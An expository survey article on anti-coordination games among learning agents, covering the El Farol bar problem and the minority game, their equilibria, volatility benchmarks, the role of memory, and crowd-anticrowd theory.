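# The Minority Game and Other Anti-Coordination Games Among Learning Agents

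## What an anti-coordination game is and how success is measured

In an anti-coordination game, a player gains by choosing differently from the others. Commuters picking between two roads are playing one, since each wants the emptier road, and so are animals looking for a feeding ground with few competitors. The opposite is a coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, where everyone does best by doing the same thing. Economists treat most anti-coordination games as congestion games, in which the value of a facility to each user depends on how many others use it.

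Research on anti-coordination games with many players took off in the 1990s, when an economist posed a puzzle about an overcrowded bar and two physicists reduced it to a game simple enough to simulate with a thousand players. Since then, economists, physicists and computer scientists have studied how well self-interested agents share a limited resource when they play such a game repeatedly, learn from the results and have nobody to direct them. The agents sometimes do better than they would by flipping coins, and sometimes far worse. The verdict can depend on which reasonable measure of success is used.

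### Two players

Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market that has room for one. A firm that enters alone earns 2, a firm that stays out earns 0, and if both enter, each loses 1. Each cell below gives Firm 1's payoff and then Firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 enters | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 enters** | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |
| **Firm 1 stays out** | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Here the two cells with a single entrant are Nash equilibria. If Firm 1 is in and Firm 2 is out, Firm 1's payoff would fall from 2 to 0 if it left, and Firm 2's would fall from 0 to −1 if it entered. Each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it is the entrant, and the rules favour neither firm.

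The game has one more equilibrium, in mixed strategies, meaning that the players choose at random with set probabilities. Each firm enters with probability 2/3. Entering then earns 2 a third of the time and −1 two thirds of the time, for an average of 0. Staying out also pays 0, so neither firm has a reason to change. This equilibrium treats the firms alike, but it is a poor one, because both enter four times in nine, neither enters one time in nine, and each earns 0 on average.

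### The El Farol problem

Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, describes the same problem with 100 people. Each Thursday they decide separately whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Those who go enjoy the evening if fewer than 60 come. They cannot consult one another and know only the attendance in past weeks. Arthur used the puzzle to simulate people who reason by trial and error, but it can also be treated as a game that the 100 play once.

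Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, writes the payoffs as G for visiting an uncrowded bar, S for staying home and B for visiting a crowded one, with G > S > B. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, use the same rule but set the payoff for staying home to zero. Papers differ on whether a bar exactly at capacity counts as crowded. Here it counts as comfortable, so if the capacity is 60, then 60 is the largest comfortable attendance and 61 is an overload.

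If exactly 60 people go, nobody gains by switching. Any of the 60 who stayed home instead would get S rather than G, and any of the 40 at home who went would be the 61st customer and get B rather than S. With any other attendance, somebody would gain by switching. Any 60 of the 100 people can be the ones who go, so the number of these equilibria is the number of ways to choose 60 people from 100, as Bell (1999) points out in *Reinforcement Learning in a Nonstationary Environment*. There are about 1.4 × 10^28 ways to do so.

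Whitehead proves that there is also exactly one equilibrium in which everyone goes with the same probability. With the payoffs in Bell's example (about 2.02 for a good evening, 1.02 for staying in, 0 for a crowded bar), that probability is 0.6. Each person's expected payoff is then 1.02 a week, the same as for staying home every week. If the same 60 people go every week instead, they get 2.02 each and the other 40 still get 1.02.

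A player can't simply work out the right answer and follow it, because everybody else can do the same. If all 100 people use a rule that forecasts a full bar, they all stay home and the bar is empty. If the rule forecasts an empty bar, they all go and fill it. Zambrano (2004), in *The Interplay Between Analytics and Computation in the Study of Congestion Externalities*, states the general point that no forecasting rule that predicts definite actions can be both correct and available to everyone. A forecast of random behaviour can be both. For example, "each person will go with probability 0.6" can be true even when all 100 people believe it and act on it.

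The problem arises when everyone follows the same rule. Sixty people who always go and forty who never do are also following definite rules, but the rules differ, and their forecasts come true every week. Kets concludes in *The Costs of Miscoordination* that if attendance ever settles down, it will be because people stay different from one another.

### The minority game

In 1997 Challet and Zhang's *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* removed the remaining details of the bar problem. An odd number N of agents choose one of two sides at the same time. Each agent on the smaller side gets a point, and the others get nothing. Because N is odd, one side is always smaller, and since the two sides are otherwise identical, no agent has a safe option like staying home.

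A common alternative makes the size of the payoff depend on how uneven the split is. If each choice is written as +1 or −1 and A is the sum of all the choices, an agent who chose a receives −a·A/N. Agents therefore gain more in a smaller minority and lose more in a larger majority. Kets (2007) reports in *The minority game* that most of the learning model's predictions still hold under this payoff. By contrast, when Challet and Zhang tried a lottery-style reward of roughly N/x − 2 points to each of x winners, attendance on a side in their simulations of 1,001 players formed two separate peaks instead of clustering around one half.

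The equilibria in which every agent makes a definite choice are exactly the splits of (N−1)/2 against (N+1)/2. With 101 agents, for example, 50 might be on the left and 51 on the right. An agent who moves from left to right joins a majority of 52 and loses. An agent who moves from right to left makes the left the majority, with 51, and also loses. So no agent gains by moving alone. In any more lopsided split, such as 49 against 52, an agent on the larger side can switch and win.

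With three agents there are eight possible outcomes. Two have everyone on the same side, and the other six are equilibria. With N agents, the number of equilibria is twice the number of ways to choose (N−1)/2 agents from N. For 101 agents, that is about 4 × 10^29, or 16 per cent of all outcomes.

These equilibria are weaker than those of the El Farol bar, where anyone who deviates from a sixty-forty split is worse off. In the minority game, the 51 losers lose whether they stay or move, so they have no reason to stay put. If one of them switches sides, the 50 agents it leaves behind win, and it loses along with the 50 previous winners. The result is another equilibrium. Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, prove that a chain of such single moves connects every 51–50 split to every other. They also show that it is an equilibrium for 50 agents to stay fixed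 on each side while the last agent chooses in any way. That agent loses every round, because whichever side it picks becomes the majority.

At the other extreme, every agent flips a fair coin. If the others do this, the two sides are equally likely to be the smaller one, so neither choice is better. Kets notes that this is the only equilibrium in which all agents behave alike. Many other equilibria lie between these extremes. For instance, Kets and Voorneveld show that it is also an equilibrium if equal numbers of agents always choose each side and the rest flip fair coins.

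The game therefore has many good outcomes, which makes it hard for the agents to settle on one. Kets points out that the usual ways of choosing among equilibria do not help, because no even split is better for everyone than another, and none is safer. Precedent does not help much either. Once people drive on the right, everyone is content to continue, but repeating an even split in the minority game means that the same 51 agents lose again. Players in such games have to "coordinate to differentiate", as Kets and Voorneveld put it, but nothing in the rules distinguishes one agent from another. The agents could reason that each should toss a fair coin, since that is the only solution that follows from their all being in the same position. But each would then have a motive to look for something better, because an agent who can guess what the others will do wins more often than one who tosses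 a coin.

### Imbalance, volatility and the random-choice benchmark

The sum A is the imbalance. An even split would make A zero, but an odd number of agents can't split evenly, so the smallest possible size of A is 1. The number of winners is (N − |A|)/2, so at most 50 of 101 agents can win. Because losers always outnumber winners, *Minority Games* (2008) describes the game as negative-sum.

The random-choice benchmark is the result when every agent flips an independent fair coin each round. Among 101 agents, the two sides then differ by about 8.0 on average, which leaves about 46.5 winners a round, short of the maximum of 50. Each agent wins 46 per cent of the time, against 49.5 per cent if the group always split as evenly as possible and the agents took turns at winning. A population of learners has to close this gap, or at least not widen it. De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics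 of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, treat fluctuations smaller than random agents would produce as a sign that the agents are to some degree cooperating, whatever their motives. The benchmark is also the equilibrium that identical, fully rational players would reach by reasoning alone, so learners who beat it have coordinated better than they could by deduction from the rules.

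Most papers report volatility, the variance of the imbalance divided by N, usually written σ²/N. If every agent chooses by coin flip, volatility is 1 for any group size. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* derives this by treating the imbalance as a random walk of N independent steps, one per agent, each with a variance of 1, so the total variance is N. Moro, in *The Minority Game*, gives the best case as 1/N, or about 0.01 for 101 agents, which the group reaches by alternating between the two most even splits. If all 101 agents kept switching sides together, volatility would be 101.

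Some papers count the agents on one side instead of summing plus and minus ones. Moving one agent to the other side changes A by 2 but the head count by only 1, so the variance of the count is a quarter of the variance of A, and coin-flippers score 0.25. *The Full Strategy Minority Game* (2011) uses this scale, so its figures must be multiplied by 4 to be comparable with Moro's. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* plots the standard deviation of the head count without dividing by N, which gives about 5 for 101 coin-flippers.

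One reason to use a variance, even though the number of winners is easier to grasp, is that it measures losses directly under the graded prize. If each agent receives −a·A/N, the payoffs of the whole population add up to −A²/N, so when A averages zero, volatility is exactly the population's average total loss per round. With one point per winner, volatility tracks payoffs less closely. Suppose 101 agents split 50 to 51 in 99 rounds out of 100 and all choose the same side in the remaining round, left and right equally often. They average 49.5 winners, far more than coin-flippers would, but their volatility is about 1.02, slightly worse than coin-flippers'. The number of winners is the fairer summary when a pile-up only loses the agents points, but the variance comes closer to what matters when a pile-up crashes a server.

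In the bar problem, variance alone can mislead in another way. If 40 customers came every week, attendance would not fluctuate, but 20 good places would go unused. De Martino and Marsili therefore track both the average gap between attendance and capacity and the squared gap.

### Winners, fairness and stability

None of these figures shows which agents win. Success has three separate standards: how many agents win, how evenly the wins are spread across agents, and whether any agent could gain by changing its behaviour alone. Four arrangements of 101 agents illustrate how these standards differ.

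| Arrangement | Average winners per round | Who wins | Could one agent gain by switching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 50 against the same 51 every round | 50 | 50 agents always, 51 never | No |
| 40 fixed on each side, 21 flipping coins | 48.6 | Fixed agents 50% of rounds, flippers 41% | No |
| Everyone flips a fair coin | 46.5 | Everyone 46% of rounds | No |
| Everyone follows one shared rule | 0 | Nobody | Yes, any of them |

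The top row has the most winners but distributes wins least equally. *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (2016), which applies the game to wireless networks, treats such even splits as the global optimum. They are optimal for total throughput, but not for a user whose device never gets a clear channel. The bottom row is equal. In the second row, the fixed agents do better than the flippers, yet no flipper can profit by joining them, because a 41st fixed agent on the left would tip the balance against the left.

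A schedule could do well on every measure. If the agents took turns in the group of 50, each round would have 50 winners, the agents would win equally often in the long run, and no agent could gain in any round by departing from the schedule. But someone has to write the schedule, and each agent has to know its place in it.

A stable outcome can also be worse for the group than an unstable one. In Bell's version of El Farol, people do best on average if they all go to the bar with a probability of about 0.5, lower than the equilibrium's 0.6. At 0.5 the bar is rarely crowded, and each person's payoff averages about 1.5 a week instead of 1.02. But going out then yields nearly 2 and staying in yields 1.02, so each person has a reason to go more often, and when they all do, the gain disappears.

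## How agents learn in the original models

In both Arthur's bar simulation and Challet and Zhang's minority game, each agent has a few simple rules, keeps a record of how well each one has done, and acts on the rule with the best record.

### Arthur's simulation

In the standard economic model of learning, as Arthur describes it, everybody uses the same forecasting model and estimates its parameters from experience. He argued that this could not work at El Farol. Past attendance is consistent with many reasonable forecasts, so nobody can deduce which one the others will use. And if everybody shared a forecast, they would all act on it in the same way and make it wrong, so people's beliefs about the bar have to differ.

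He gave each of 100 simulated people a personal set of predictors, which are formulas that turn past attendance into a forecast for the coming week. If attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and then 35, four of his predictors work out like this:

| Predictor | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same as last week | 35 | Go |
| Last week's figure mirrored around 50 | 65 | Stay home |
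| Same as two weeks ago | 22 | Go |
| Same as five weeks ago | 76 | Stay home |

Arthur wrote several dozen predictors, made many copies of each, and gave each person a random set of them, such as 6, 12 or 23. Each week, a person uses whichever of their predictors has been most accurate lately, and goes to the bar if it forecasts fewer than 60 people. Once attendance is known, they update the accuracy of all their predictors, including the ones they did not use.

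Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average always converged to 60. On average, 40 per cent of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 and 60 per cent forecast fewer. People kept switching predictors, so the membership of the two groups kept changing. Arthur compared this to a forest that keeps its outline while individual trees come and go. Cycles died out because people who noticed that the bar filled up every third week stayed home that week and broke the pattern. He got the same results with different kinds and numbers of predictors.

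Arthur's explanation is that wrong forecasts correct themselves. If, for some time, 70 per cent of the people forecast more than 60, only 30 turn up. This improves the record of predictors that forecast about 30 and damages the record of the high ones, so more people start going. Arthur did not prove that this process must bring attendance to 60, and he thought an exact argument would be difficult. The process also needs a reasonable variety of predictors, because if every predictor forecast fewer than 60, everybody would go every week.

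An average attendance of 60 is a modest achievement, because people who each went with probability 0.6 would also average 60, with a standard deviation of about 5. Arthur did not report whether attendance in his simulation stayed closer to capacity than that.

### The minority game, step by step

Challet and Zhang kept this way of learning, but their agents see only which side won, without the head count, and predict a side instead of a number. The game has three settings: the number of agents N, the memory m, and the number of strategies per agent S. A strategy is a table that lists a choice for every possible history of the last m winning sides.

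Before the first round, each agent draws S strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. All scores start at zero, and a random string of m winning sides stands in for the missing history. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Every agent sees the last m winning sides.
2. Each agent picks the strategy with the highest score among its own S, tossing a coin if there is a tie.
3. The agent finds the current history in that strategy's table and makes the choice listed there.
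4. The smaller side wins, and each agent on it gets a point.
5. Each agent adds a point to every one of its S strategies that listed the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy.
6. The new winning side joins the history, and the oldest one drops out.

In some versions, strategies that were wrong also lose a point. If a strategy lists the choice a and the imbalance is A, its new score is the old score minus the sign of a·A. This rule ranks the strategies in the same order as step 5.

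In this example round, three agents, X, Y and Z, each have a memory of 2 and two strategies. They have already played three rounds. Left (L) won the second and right (R) won the third, so the current history is LR.

| History | X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 | Z1 | Z2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | R | L | L | L | L | L |
| **LR** | **L** | **R** | **R** | **R** | **R** | **L** |
| RL | R | R | L | R | R | L |
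| RR | L | L | R | R | L | R |
| Score before the round | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score after the round | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

X follows X1, which leads by 2 points to 1, and goes left. Y follows Y1 and goes right. Z's strategies are tied, so Z tosses a coin, gets Z1, and goes right. X wins because it is alone on the left. X1 and Z2 both listed left for this history, so each gains a point.

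The history is now RL. In the next round, Z switches to Z2, which has the higher score, and goes left. Y goes left too, so X wins again on the right. Z2 gained its lead without being used. If Z had used it in the earlier round, X and Z would both have been on the left and both would have lost, so the scoring credited Z2 with a win that Z would not have gotten by using it.

### What the agents know and what they can change

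With a memory of m, a strategy has 2^m rows, and each row contains either left or right. There are therefore 2^(2^m) possible strategies, which is 16 for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and 4,294,967,296 for m = 5. When there are only 16, agents often hold matching strategies. In the example, X2 and Z1 are identical, and X1 and Y1 differ in every row. Overlaps like these are why volatility changes so much with memory.

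No agent knows what any other agent chose or which strategies the others hold. An agent affects the others only by adding one choice to the total, and the others learn only which side was smaller about the total. Physicists call this a mean-field interaction, and Moro lists it among the features that make the game suitable for the methods of statistical physics.

An agent's strategies never change. It learns only by re-ranking the few it holds, so how well it can adapt depends on which ones it drew. Y could not have gone left in the round above, because both of its strategies prescribe right after LR. In Q-learning, by contrast, an agent estimates the value of each action from the rewards it has received.

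Challet and Zhang also checked whether some strategies are better than others. They compared the average scores of all the strategies in play after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 rounds and found that the averages drew closer together. Some agents still did consistently better than others, which they attributed to luck, timing and the combination of strategies an agent held. Agents who switched strategies more often tended to win less. In populations of 1,001 agents with a memory of 5, agents generally did worse as the number of strategies each one held rose from 2 to 9.

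### Does the real history matter?

Agents in the minority game coordinate about as well when the history they react to is random. Cavagna showed this in *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1999). He ran the game with 101 agents and two strategies each, but in every round he replaced the history with a random string of winning sides, the same for all agents. The agents looked up that string in their strategy tables and scored their strategies against the side that actually won. As he varied m, the variance followed almost the same curve as in the original game, with its minimum in the same place. Around that minimum, the agents still split between the two sides more evenly than if they had flipped coins.

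The coordination disappeared when Cavagna gave each agent a different invented history, and the results matched coin-flipping for all values of m and S. The history therefore works as a shared signal that determines which row every agent reads, and its length matters because it sets the number of rows. De Martino and Marsili add that "memory" was a poor name for m, since the agents' memory of past rounds is in their scores.

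*Minority Game: a mean-field-like approach* reports that Robert Savit, whose group had studied how volatility depends on memory, answered that the two versions were "fundamentally the same". Drawing a history at random changes which row comes up next, but not what tends to happen when a given row comes up again.

Later work found that games with real histories and games with randomly drawn ones agree only in part, depending on the information ratio alpha, which is the number of possible histories divided by the number of agents (2^m/N). *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* (Challet and Marsili, 2000) starts from the fact that real histories follow one another in a restricted order. After LR, for example, the next history can only be RL or RR. If each side is equally likely to win after every history, the game still visits all the histories equally often, and drawing them at random is a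 fair substitute. With two strategies per agent, this holds when alpha is below a critical value of about 0.34.

Above that value, one side wins more often than the other after some histories, so some histories occur more often than others. The agents then effectively face fewer histories, and both volatility and predictability are lower than with random histories. Random histories drawn with the same unequal frequencies would give the same results, but those frequencies depend on which strategies the agents hold, so nobody knows them until the game has run.

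In *Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories* (2005), Coolen derived exact equations for an infinitely large population that sees its real history. His approximate solution has the same critical value as the random version but differs from it above that value, and it agrees closely with simulations of 8,193 agents. Coolen also remarked that agents in a real market could easily detect a deception like Cavagna's. A real record shifts by one place each round, while a freshly drawn string is unrelated to the one before.

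The two versions also differ when alpha is below about 0.2. Ho, Man and colleagues, in *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, simulated up to 3,232 agents and found that real histories produce higher volatility than random ones in this range. For a given alpha, the gap grows with the number of agents. Cavagna could not have seen it clearly with 101 agents, because an alpha below 0.2 then means a memory of 4 or less, and at that size results differ between runs by more than the gap.

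Ho and colleagues use a cycle to explain why the swings are larger with real histories than with random ones. When there are many agents and few possible histories, each history tends to come up once every 2^m rounds, and the side that won after it last time tends to lose the next time. After 2^(m+1) rounds, each history has come up twice and each side has won once after it, so every strategy's score is back where it started. The agents therefore never build up a strong preference for one strategy, and they keep switching together. Random histories come up unevenly, so the scores can drift apart, more agents stick with one strategy, and the swings are smaller.

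Hung and Liaw, in *Effective memory of the minority game*, got a similar result with 20,001 agents. They added a third version of the game, which runs through all the histories in a fixed order regardless of which side wins. At low alpha, volatility was lowest with random histories, higher with real ones and highest with the fixed order. With 1,024 possible histories, the game with real histories behaved like a fixed-order game with about 24 histories, and the game with random histories behaved like one with about 4.

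Ho's group also published a comment criticising Coolen for concluding that the two versions agree below the critical value (Ho, Man and colleagues, in *Comment on 'Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories'*). Coolen replied that he had solved his equations only above that value and had claimed nothing about the region below it. His original paper does have a footnote on that region, which allows that the two versions may develop differently over time but also cites earlier simulations in which their long-run averages were identical.

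These differences are mostly in the size of the swings. Larger differences appear when the rules of the game change. In *Minority game with arbitrary cutoffs*, Johnson, Hui and colleagues gave 101 agents a bar with room for 30 and told them each week only whether it had been overcrowded. With real histories, some runs settled into a state in which the bar was overcrowded every week and attendance hardly varied. In those runs, more than 30 agents happened to hold two strategies that both had them go after an unbroken record of overcrowding. With no other strategy to try, they went and lost every week, while the others stayed at home and won. This never happens with random histories, because the unbroken record does not persist.

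Whether the history is real or random also matters if agents fully account for the effect of their own choices on the total. De Martino and Marsili report that every agent then settles on a single strategy, and the real history falls into a short cycle of roughly √(2^m) histories. This makes volatility lower than it is with random histories.

Agents can profit from studying the past when some of them look further back than others. Johnson, Hui and colleagues, in *Enhanced winnings in a mixed-ability population playing a minority game*, mixed agents with memories of 3 and 6 rounds and gave each agent seven strategies. When more than 45 of the 101 agents had the short memory, the long-memory agents won more than half of their rounds on average. A group of agents with the same memory length can never do that, and the long-memory agents never did it when the histories were random. The short-memory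 agents leave patterns in the record that are too long for them to see but that the long-memory agents can exploit.

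## Why crowds form and when they cancel

Whether the agents do better or worse than coin-flippers depends mainly on how long their memory is relative to the size of the population. Savit, Manuca and Riolo ran the minority game with 101 agents, each holding two strategies, and varied only the memory m (*Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*). For each value of m, they ran 32 games with newly drawn strategies and measured the standard deviation of the number of agents on one side in each game, which would be about 5 if every agent flipped a coin.

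With a memory of 2 or 3, the swings were far larger than the coin-flip level. They also differed a great deal between games with the same settings, depending on which strategies the agents had drawn. The swings shrank as memory increased, falling below the coin-flip level by m = 5 and reaching their smallest size at m = 6. With longer memories they slowly grew again, approaching the coin-flip level from below.

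### One curve for every population size

Savit and colleagues repeated the experiment with between 11 and 1,001 agents. The curve had the same shape for every population size, but its minimum occurred at a longer memory in larger populations. At m = 3, which is on the crowded side of the minimum, the standard deviation grew in proportion to N. At m = 16, on the other side, it grew in proportion to the square root of N, as it does for coin-flippers.

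When they divided the variance by N and plotted it against alpha, the information ratio 2^m/N, the points for all populations fell on nearly the same curve. Moro shows the same result for 101 to 701 agents. Doubling the population therefore has about the same effect on volatility as shortening everyone's memory by one round. For 101 agents with two strategies each, the curve looks like this:

| Memory m | Possible histories | Alpha | Volatility (coin-flippers = 1) |
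|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.04 | Several times higher |
| 5 | 32 | 0.32 | Below 1 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.63 | Lowest for a whole-number memory |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10.1 | Slightly below 1 |

Alpha doubles with each extra round of memory, so whole-number memory lengths locate the minimum only roughly. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, the same group merged some pairs of histories that differ only in their oldest round, which gives strategy tables of intermediate sizes, such as 40 rows. With 101 agents, volatility was lowest between m = 5.2 and m = 5.7. The group used several population sizes to estimate that the minimum is at an alpha of about 0.35. *Econophysics* (2009) places it at the critical value, 0.3374.

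In a population of 101, the two kinds of behaviour overlap between m = 4.8 and m = 5.5. In that range, some games had the large, variable swings of short memory and others, with identical settings, had the small swings of long memory.

The single curve may also depend on all agents competing over the same total. *Hypergraph Minority Game with Local Hyperedge Payoffs* (2026) studies a version in which payoffs depend on small local groups. Its simulation results for different numbers of agents did not fall on the single curve that the approximate theory predicted.

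### Crowds and anticrowds

Johnson, Hart and Hui, in *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market*, explained the curve by counting how many agents use each strategy. Agents using the same strategy form a crowd, because they all make the same choice whatever the history. Agents using the exact opposite strategy form an anticrowd, and each of them cancels one member of the crowd by always choosing the other side.

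The number of possible strategies is misleadingly large for this count, because most strategies for m = 5 differ from others in only a row or two. Challet and Zhang had shown that a much smaller set of 2^(m+1) strategies, or 64 for m = 5, gives nearly the same results. This set consists of pairs of opposites, and two strategies from different pairs agree after exactly half of the histories. The choices of different pairs are therefore uncorrelated on average, so their variances can be added.

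Suppose 30 agents use a strategy and 5 use its opposite. Depending on the history, this pair puts either 30 agents or 5 agents on the left. The average is 17.5, and the actual number is always 12.5 away from it, so the variance is 12.5², or about 156. That is a quarter of the squared difference between 30 and 5. In general, if n is the size of each crowd and n̄ the size of its anticrowd,

variance of the head count = ¼ × the sum over all pairs of (n − n̄)²

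| Agents | Variance they add | If they flipped coins instead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 against 5 | 156.25 | 8.75 |
| 30 against 28 | 1 | 14.5 |
| 100 agents, with no shared or opposite strategies | 25 | 25 |

A large crowd adds little variance if its anticrowd is nearly as large. The combined choices of the 58 agents in the second row vary much less than those of 58 coin-flippers, even though the agents move in two blocks. Multiplying these variances by 4 and dividing by N gives the volatility.

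### Why short memory produces pile-ups

With a memory of 2, the small set has only 8 strategies, and 101 agents hold 202 between them. An agent uses the strategy ranked first whenever it holds it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in two tries is 15/64. About 24 agents therefore use the top strategy. An agent uses the lowest-ranked strategy only if it drew it twice, which has a chance of 1/64, so only one or two agents do. Because a strategy and its opposite always have opposite scores, the best strategy is paired with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. If agents are spread evenly over all possible combinations and no scores are tied, the expected numbers are:

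| Ranks of the pair | Crowd | Anticrowd | Variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | 23.7 | 1.6 | 122 |
| 2 and 7 | 20.5 | 4.7 | 62 |
| 3 and 6 | 17.4 | 7.9 | 22 |
| 4 and 5 | 14.2 | 11.0 | 2 |

The total variance is about 209, compared with 25 for coin-flippers, which corresponds to a volatility of about 8.3. Volatility in real games tends to be somewhat lower, partly because scores are often tied and agents who toss a coin between tied strategies move from the larger crowds to the smaller ones. In *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Market Games*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues work through a round in which the largest crowd has 31 agents and its opposing crowd has 2 if every tie goes to the strategy listed first. After one possible set of coin tosses, the crowds have 28 and 7 agents, and the total variance from the formula falls from 243 to 183.

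Every crowd in the table is a fixed share of N, so doubling the number of agents while keeping the same memory doubles every difference and quadruples the variance. If the agents flipped coins, the variance would only double. In the crowded regime, variance therefore grows as N² and volatility grows in proportion to N.

Savit and colleagues reached the same N² scaling from a cycle in which the side that wins after a given history loses the next time that history appears. At the first appearance, the agents split almost evenly. If left wins, every agent with at least one strategy that prescribes left goes left at the next appearance. In a large population that is about 75 per cent of agents, because only a quarter hold two strategies that both prescribe right. This crowd loses, which levels the scores again, so a crowd proportional to N forms at every second appearance of a history.

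Crowding gets worse when agents hold more strategies. If each agent held every strategy, all of them would choose the same side every second time a given history appeared. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* gives the variance of the head count in that case as N(N+1)/8, which corresponds to a volatility of 51 for 101 agents.

The pile-ups fade as memory gets longer because more rounds, about 2^m, pass before the same history returns. In each round, the score gap between an agent's two strategies may widen or narrow. The chance that the gap ends up where it began is roughly 1/√(2^m), so about N/√(2^m) agents still react together when the history returns. Random choices alone produce fluctuations of about √N agents, so the pile-up dominates when N/√(2^m) is larger than √N, or when 2^m is smaller than N. The group offered this only as a rough estimate, and it puts the change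 at an alpha of 1 instead of 0.35, but it shows why the ratio of 2^m to N is the quantity that matters.

### From the minimum to long memory

In Hart, Jefferies and colleagues, *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, the sum over pairs becomes a set of short formulas. For two strategies per agent, and converted to volatility, they are approximately:

- 1/(3 × alpha) for short memory, if the most popular strategy always faces the least popular one
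- 1/(6 × alpha) for short memory, if a strategy's opposite is equally likely to be anywhere in the order of popularity
- 1 − 1/(2 × alpha) for long memory

All three depend on m and N only through alpha, as the simulation results do. Most simulated games with short memory fall between the first two.

Volatility falls partly because the agents are spread over more strategies, which makes each crowd smaller. This alone can't take volatility far below the benchmark, since the first formula still gives about 1.05 at m = 5. The rest of the fall has to come from better matching between crowds and anticrowds. Hart and colleagues looked for this matching by recording where the opposite of the most popular strategy ranked in popularity. At m = 2 it ranked last. At m = 5 it was usually among the most popular, so the two largest groups often worked against each other. At m = 10 it could have any rank.

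Johnson and colleagues attribute the anticrowds to agents whose strategies all have low scores. Such an agent must still use one of them, and so ends up opposing the crowd. The chance that all of an agent's strategies rank in the bottom half is 1 in 4 with two strategies and 1 in 64 with six. In simulations, the dip in volatility becomes shallower as agents hold more strategies and disappears when they hold very many, which fits this explanation.

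At m = 10 the small set contains 2,048 strategies, so hardly any of the 101 agents share one, and the chance that somebody is using the exact opposite of a given agent's strategy is about 5 per cent. The formula for long memory gives a volatility of 0.95. *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games* has separate evidence that the agents are acting almost independently by this point. For each history, it compares how often each side won with how often it would win if all agents chose at random between their two strategies. The frequencies differed by a few per cent at m = 8 and were nearly identical at m = 11.

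### What the theory borrows from the simulations

The crowd-anticrowd theory agrees very well with the simulations over the whole range of memory, but partly because it takes some of its inputs from them. The first comparison in Hart and colleagues took the crowd sizes from the simulated game, so it confirms that the variance can be split into independent pairs but does not predict the variance from the rules. The fuller version calculates the crowd sizes from a formula, but still takes from the simulation the probability that one strategy in the popularity list is the opposite of another. This probability produces the close matching at m = 5, and *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* states that no exact expression for it is known. The argument about stuck agents explains why anticrowds exist, but not why they are nearly as large as the crowds at one particular memory length.

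Johnson and colleagues avoided the simulation by making a reasonable guess. They took the probability that a strategy's opposite is in use to be N/2^(m+1), or 1 if there are more agents than strategies. The predicted curves were close to the simulated ones for two, four and six strategies per agent, and changing the exact formula made little difference.

The theory also assumes that all histories come up about equally often, which is not true of real histories above the critical alpha.

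The same idea applied to the El Farol bar shows that Arthur's customers probably did worse than people choosing at random. Johnson and colleagues simulated a bar whose customers drew their predictors from a pool of 60. The swings in attendance matched an estimate that treated everyone using the same predictor as a crowd, and did not match the swings of people deciding independently. For 100 people with six predictors each and a capacity of 60, the estimate gives a standard deviation of about 11, compared with 5 for independent choices. It leaves out anticrowds, which are harder to define when predictors forecast a number.

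### Using the worse strategy on purpose

If crowds are too large because every agent uses its best strategy, they should shrink if agents sometimes use a worse one. Hart, Jefferies and colleagues (2000) calculated the effect in *Generalized strategies in the Minority Game*. Suppose each agent has two strategies and uses the lower-scoring one with probability θ. Some agents then move from each crowd to the smaller groups, and the difference between every crowd and its anticrowd shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2θ. With θ = 0.25 and a memory of 2, the largest crowd in the table above goes from 24 against 2 to 18 against 7. All the differences are halved, so volatility falls to a quarter, from 8.3 to about 2.1.

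According to the formulas, a group of 101 agents with a memory of 2 starts to beat coin-flippers when θ is between a quarter and a third. Simulations agreed with the theory up to about θ = 0.35. Beyond that, the simulated swings levelled off at a standard deviation of 4.5, whereas the theory predicts that they vanish at θ = 0.5. The two differ because the formula uses the average size of each crowd, and the actual sizes vary from round to round even when the averages are equal. A corrected calculation gave 4.7. Both figures are a little below the 5.0 of coin-flippers, so agents with a very short memory can do better by ignoring their scores than by following them.

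### Changing the prize

In *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, Li, VanDeemen and Savit replaced the single point for each winner with a prize that depends on the number of winners, and scored strategies by the same rule. In one version the winners shared a fixed sum. In some others the prize rose steeply as the minority got smaller, and in others it rose with the minority's size. They used populations of 51, 101 and 201 agents.

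Volatility was lowest at an alpha of about 0.35 in every version, and at most values of alpha it was almost the same between versions. The minimum did not move even when winners got 10 points instead of 1 whenever the minority had exactly 43 members. *Deterministic Dynamics in the Minority Game* explains this with the crowd-anticrowd theory, since popular strategies and their opposites match up similarly for a wide range of payoffs.

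This can leave the agents worse off. When the prize is inversely proportional to the square of the minority's share, for example, the population earns the most in total from very uneven splits. Average earnings were therefore lowest around the minimum, where the splits were most even. To profit from small minorities, agents would have to take turns losing. Li and colleagues point out that a strategy's score only measures how well it has done on average, so the learning rule would not lead an agent to accept losses now for a larger win later.

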